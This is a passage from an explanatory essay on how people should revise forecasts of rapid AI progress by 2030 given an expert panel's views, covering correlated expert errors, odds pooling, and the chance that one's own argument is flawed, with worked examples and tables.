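A reader might instead already have all of the experts' evidence. Their forecast then gives her no new evidence about AI, but it can still help her judge whether her own analysis is sound. If she trusts that analysis as much as theirs, philosophers who hold the steadfast view would let her keep her forecast, while those who hold the conciliatory view would have her move it about halfway toward theirs. On either view, she can keep her forecast if she has good independent reason to think her analysis is much better than theirs.

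Easwaran and colleagues show how to calculate how far forecasters should move when they share evidence. Two meteorologists look at the same data, which support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that the right figure is 60%, so each says 55%. Their agreement is evidence about which figure the data support. It makes them 90% sure that the figure is 60%, so they should both say 58%. If they instead treated their answers as separate evidence about rain and multiplied the odds, they would move too far, to 60%.

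The difference grows with the size of the group. Multiplying the odds of fifty such meteorologists gives a 99.996% chance of rain, although they all know that the data can't support more than 60%. Their agreement can make them nearly certain of what the data show, but they should still be unsure whether it will rain.

### What a panel of 339 is worth

Counting every LEAP panelist as a separate source of evidence gives a similarly absurd result. If one expert's move from 5% to 23% is evidence of 5.7 to 1, then the same move by 339 independent experts is evidence of more than 10²⁵⁵ to 1, and even Ruth should be certain of rapid progress. Using the ratio of 5.7 once means treating the whole panel as one well-informed person.

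In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how much a group is worth when its members tend to make the same errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ (rho). The equivalent number of independent people is

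n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part unique to that person. Averaging over more people shrinks only the second part. With ρ = 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance of each person's error, so LEAP's 339 experts are equivalent to 339/102.4, or about 3.3, independent experts. Recruiting a million more would hardly help, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1 the panel is equivalent to about 10 independent experts, and at ρ = 0.5 to about two.

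Nobody knows ρ for forecasts of AI in 2030, and you can't estimate it from the spread of LEAP's answers. A shared error moves all the answers together, so they could be widely spread or tightly clustered around a number that is much too high. FRI's narrow confidence interval doesn't account for shared errors. The experts' early record suggests that these errors are large, since most of them underestimated the same mathematics benchmark.

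Correlation also changes how much weight readers should give their own forecasts. Under the modest rule that gives Ruth one vote among 340, averaging probabilities takes her to 22.9%. If the panel is worth only 3.3 independent people and her errors are independent of theirs, she should get one vote out of 4.3. That takes her to 17.7% by averaging probabilities, or 4.5% by averaging log-odds. The equal averages in the first table give her even more weight, because they count the panel as one person no more reliable than she is.

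But this only helps Ruth if her errors are independent. If she relies on the same papers, benchmarks and arguments as the experts, she probably shares some of their errors and deserves less extra weight. If her errors are as closely correlated with theirs as theirs are with each other, her forecast again counts as one vote in 340. An unusual conclusion doesn't prove that a person's errors are independent, because she may have made the common mistakes and added one of her own.

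Although the panel is worth about three people, the two methods shouldn't be combined by raising the ratio of 5.7 to the third power. That would give about 180, which would take Ruth to 1.8% and Paul to 95%. Clemen and Winkler's result concerns the precision of estimates, and three people's worth of precision is not three separate bodies of evidence. Panelists who have all read the same research may correct each other's mistakes and still have only one body of evidence among them.

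Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving smaller weights to people whose opinions partly depend on each other, and raising each person's odds to the power of their weight. In one of their examples, two people who each think a claim is 60% likely share their estimates, multiply their odds and both move to 69%. A third person, who starts at 80%, then learns their new estimates. If she multiplies her odds by both of theirs at full weight, she reaches 95%, but this counts each original opinion twice. If she gives each a weight of one half, she reaches 90%, which is correct if the two original opinions were independent. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general. For LEAP, treating the panel as one person is the cautious choice.

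### The chance that your own argument is wrong

The strength of Ruth's case depends less on pooling rules than on how sure she can be of her own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters. A calculation that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance if the calculation is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

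P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in a million risk, which is a thousand times the calculated risk.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential paper on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, estimated that the risk of the collider producing a type of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning,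 which had relied on the Earth's survival so far even though nobody could have observed any other outcome.

Ruth's argument might be the one Bouchard made, that AI needs far more practice than people do and that data and electricity can't make up the difference. If the argument is sound, the chance of rapid progress is 0.01%. If she allows a 1% chance that it is unsound and would then accept the experts' 23%, her forecast is

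0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 23% = 0.24%.

Nearly all of this figure comes from the possibility that she is wrong. It is also a weighted average of her number and the experts' that gives theirs 1% of the weight. An equal average, which took her to 11.5%, amounts to assuming that her argument has a 50% chance of failing and that 23% is the right answer if it does.

Error rates in published research are a rough guide to the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory.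 In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

Ruth's argument is less exact than Kelvin's. It could fail if StarCraft is a poor guide to other skills, if someone finds a more efficient way to train AI, or if a system can make rapid progress without learning as people do. A 1% chance of failure seems too low for a claim about what a young technology can't do in five years, and even 10% would imply confidence in the argument.

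The other number in the formula, Ruth's fallback probability if her argument fails, is harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Ruth can fairly reply that it need not be the experts' 23%, because she can fall back on whatever her remaining evidence supports. That evidence may include a second argument, for example that no robot will be able to repair the plumbing in any home by 2030. Ord and colleagues agree that a second, independent argument reduces the danger. The table shows how much the fallback probability matters.

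| Chance that Ruth's argument is unsound | Fallback 23% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 1% | Fallback 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 6.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If Ruth's main argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, she can stay near 0.01% only if she would give rapid progress well under 0.1% without it. Her second argument would have to be almost as strong as the first and still hold given whatever refuted the first. That is hard to believe when both rest on the same view of what current AI lacks. If that view is wrong, the experts are also more likely to be right, because many of them doubted it. If her main argument fails, a probability of a few per cent seems more reasonable than either 23% or 0.1%.

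Ruth could also reply that her 0.01% already includes the chance that she is wrong, so putting it through the formula would count that chance twice. If she first concluded that rapid progress was impossible and then chose 0.01% to allow for error, she has already done the calculation, but with a very small allowance. She must think that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the fallback is at most 0.01%.

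Very small probabilities can be reasonable. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery without them. But a lottery organiser knows how many tickets there are and how the machine draws them, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AI in 2030.

The formula hardly changes moderate forecasts. With a 1% chance of a flaw and 23% as the fallback, Paul moves from 10% to 10.1% and Vera from 60% to 59.6%. The formula matters more for people who are nearly certain that rapid progress is coming. Someone at 99.99% would drop to 99.2%, making their chance of being wrong about 80 times higher.

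Ruth may also distrust the whole method. Ord and colleagues consider the same objection to their own paper, and point out that a person can be very doubtful about the method and still have to change their estimate. If Ruth is 90% sure that she should ignore this argument and 10% sure that it correctly gives her 0.24%, her forecast becomes 0.03%, three times the original.

### If the experts' probability is really 5%

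A vote-share forecast of 23% could correspond to a probability of about 5% if the experts expected many of their colleagues to mistakenly vote "rapid". Repeating the calculations with 5% gives the following results.

| Method | Ruth (0.01%) | Paul (10%) | Vera (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 2.5% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Average of log-odds | 0.23% | 7.1% | 22% |
| Evidence, if the experts started at 5% | 0.01% | 10% | 60% |
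| Evidence, if the experts started at 1% | 0.05% | 37% | 89% |
| 10% chance of a flaw, with 5% as the fallback | 0.5% | 9.5% | 54.5% |

Ruth is still far below the experts, and every method except one raises her forecast at least fivefold. Vera is still far above them. The change matters most for Paul, because averaging now lowers his forecast instead of raising it. The evidence method is just as sensitive to the figure the experts report. If they started at 5%, a report of 23% multiplies the odds by 5.7, while a report of 5% leaves them unchanged.

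### When to move, and how far

People should move a lot when their forecast is extreme, depends on one line of argument, and makes little allowance for error. If Ruth gives her argument a 10% chance of being flawed and her fallback forecast is between 1% and 5%, her new forecast is 0.1% to 0.5%, which is 10 to 50 times her original number. She doesn't have to go to 11.5% unless she thinks her argument is as likely to fail as to succeed. Her forecast rises by less than one percentage point, so she can still think that rapid progress almost certainly won't happen by 2030, but she can no longer compare it to learning that John F. Kennedy is alive.

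A person with a moderate forecast should also move a lot if little evidence supports it. If Vera got her 60% from one persuasive podcast, she has much less evidence than the experts and none that they lack, so she should end close to their figure. If she has studied AI for years using the same public information as the panel, averaging her forecast equally with theirs would bring her down to about 40%. If she has seen unpublished results from a leading AI company, she would have reason to stay much closer to 60%, provided that the results bear on robots and scientific research as well as software.

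Paul should change his forecast only a little. Averaging it with the experts' probability raises it to about 16% if theirs is 23% and lowers it to about 7% if theirs is 5%. He doesn't know which reading is closer to the truth, and a mixture of the two would leave him only slightly above 10%. He would need to know much more about where the experts started before he could justify 39%.

A reader shouldn't change her forecast at all if it already gives proper weight to what experts think, or if she would have expected the same survey result whether or not rapid progress was coming. She also shouldn't change it if she has all of the experts' evidence and a track record of analysing such evidence better than they do.
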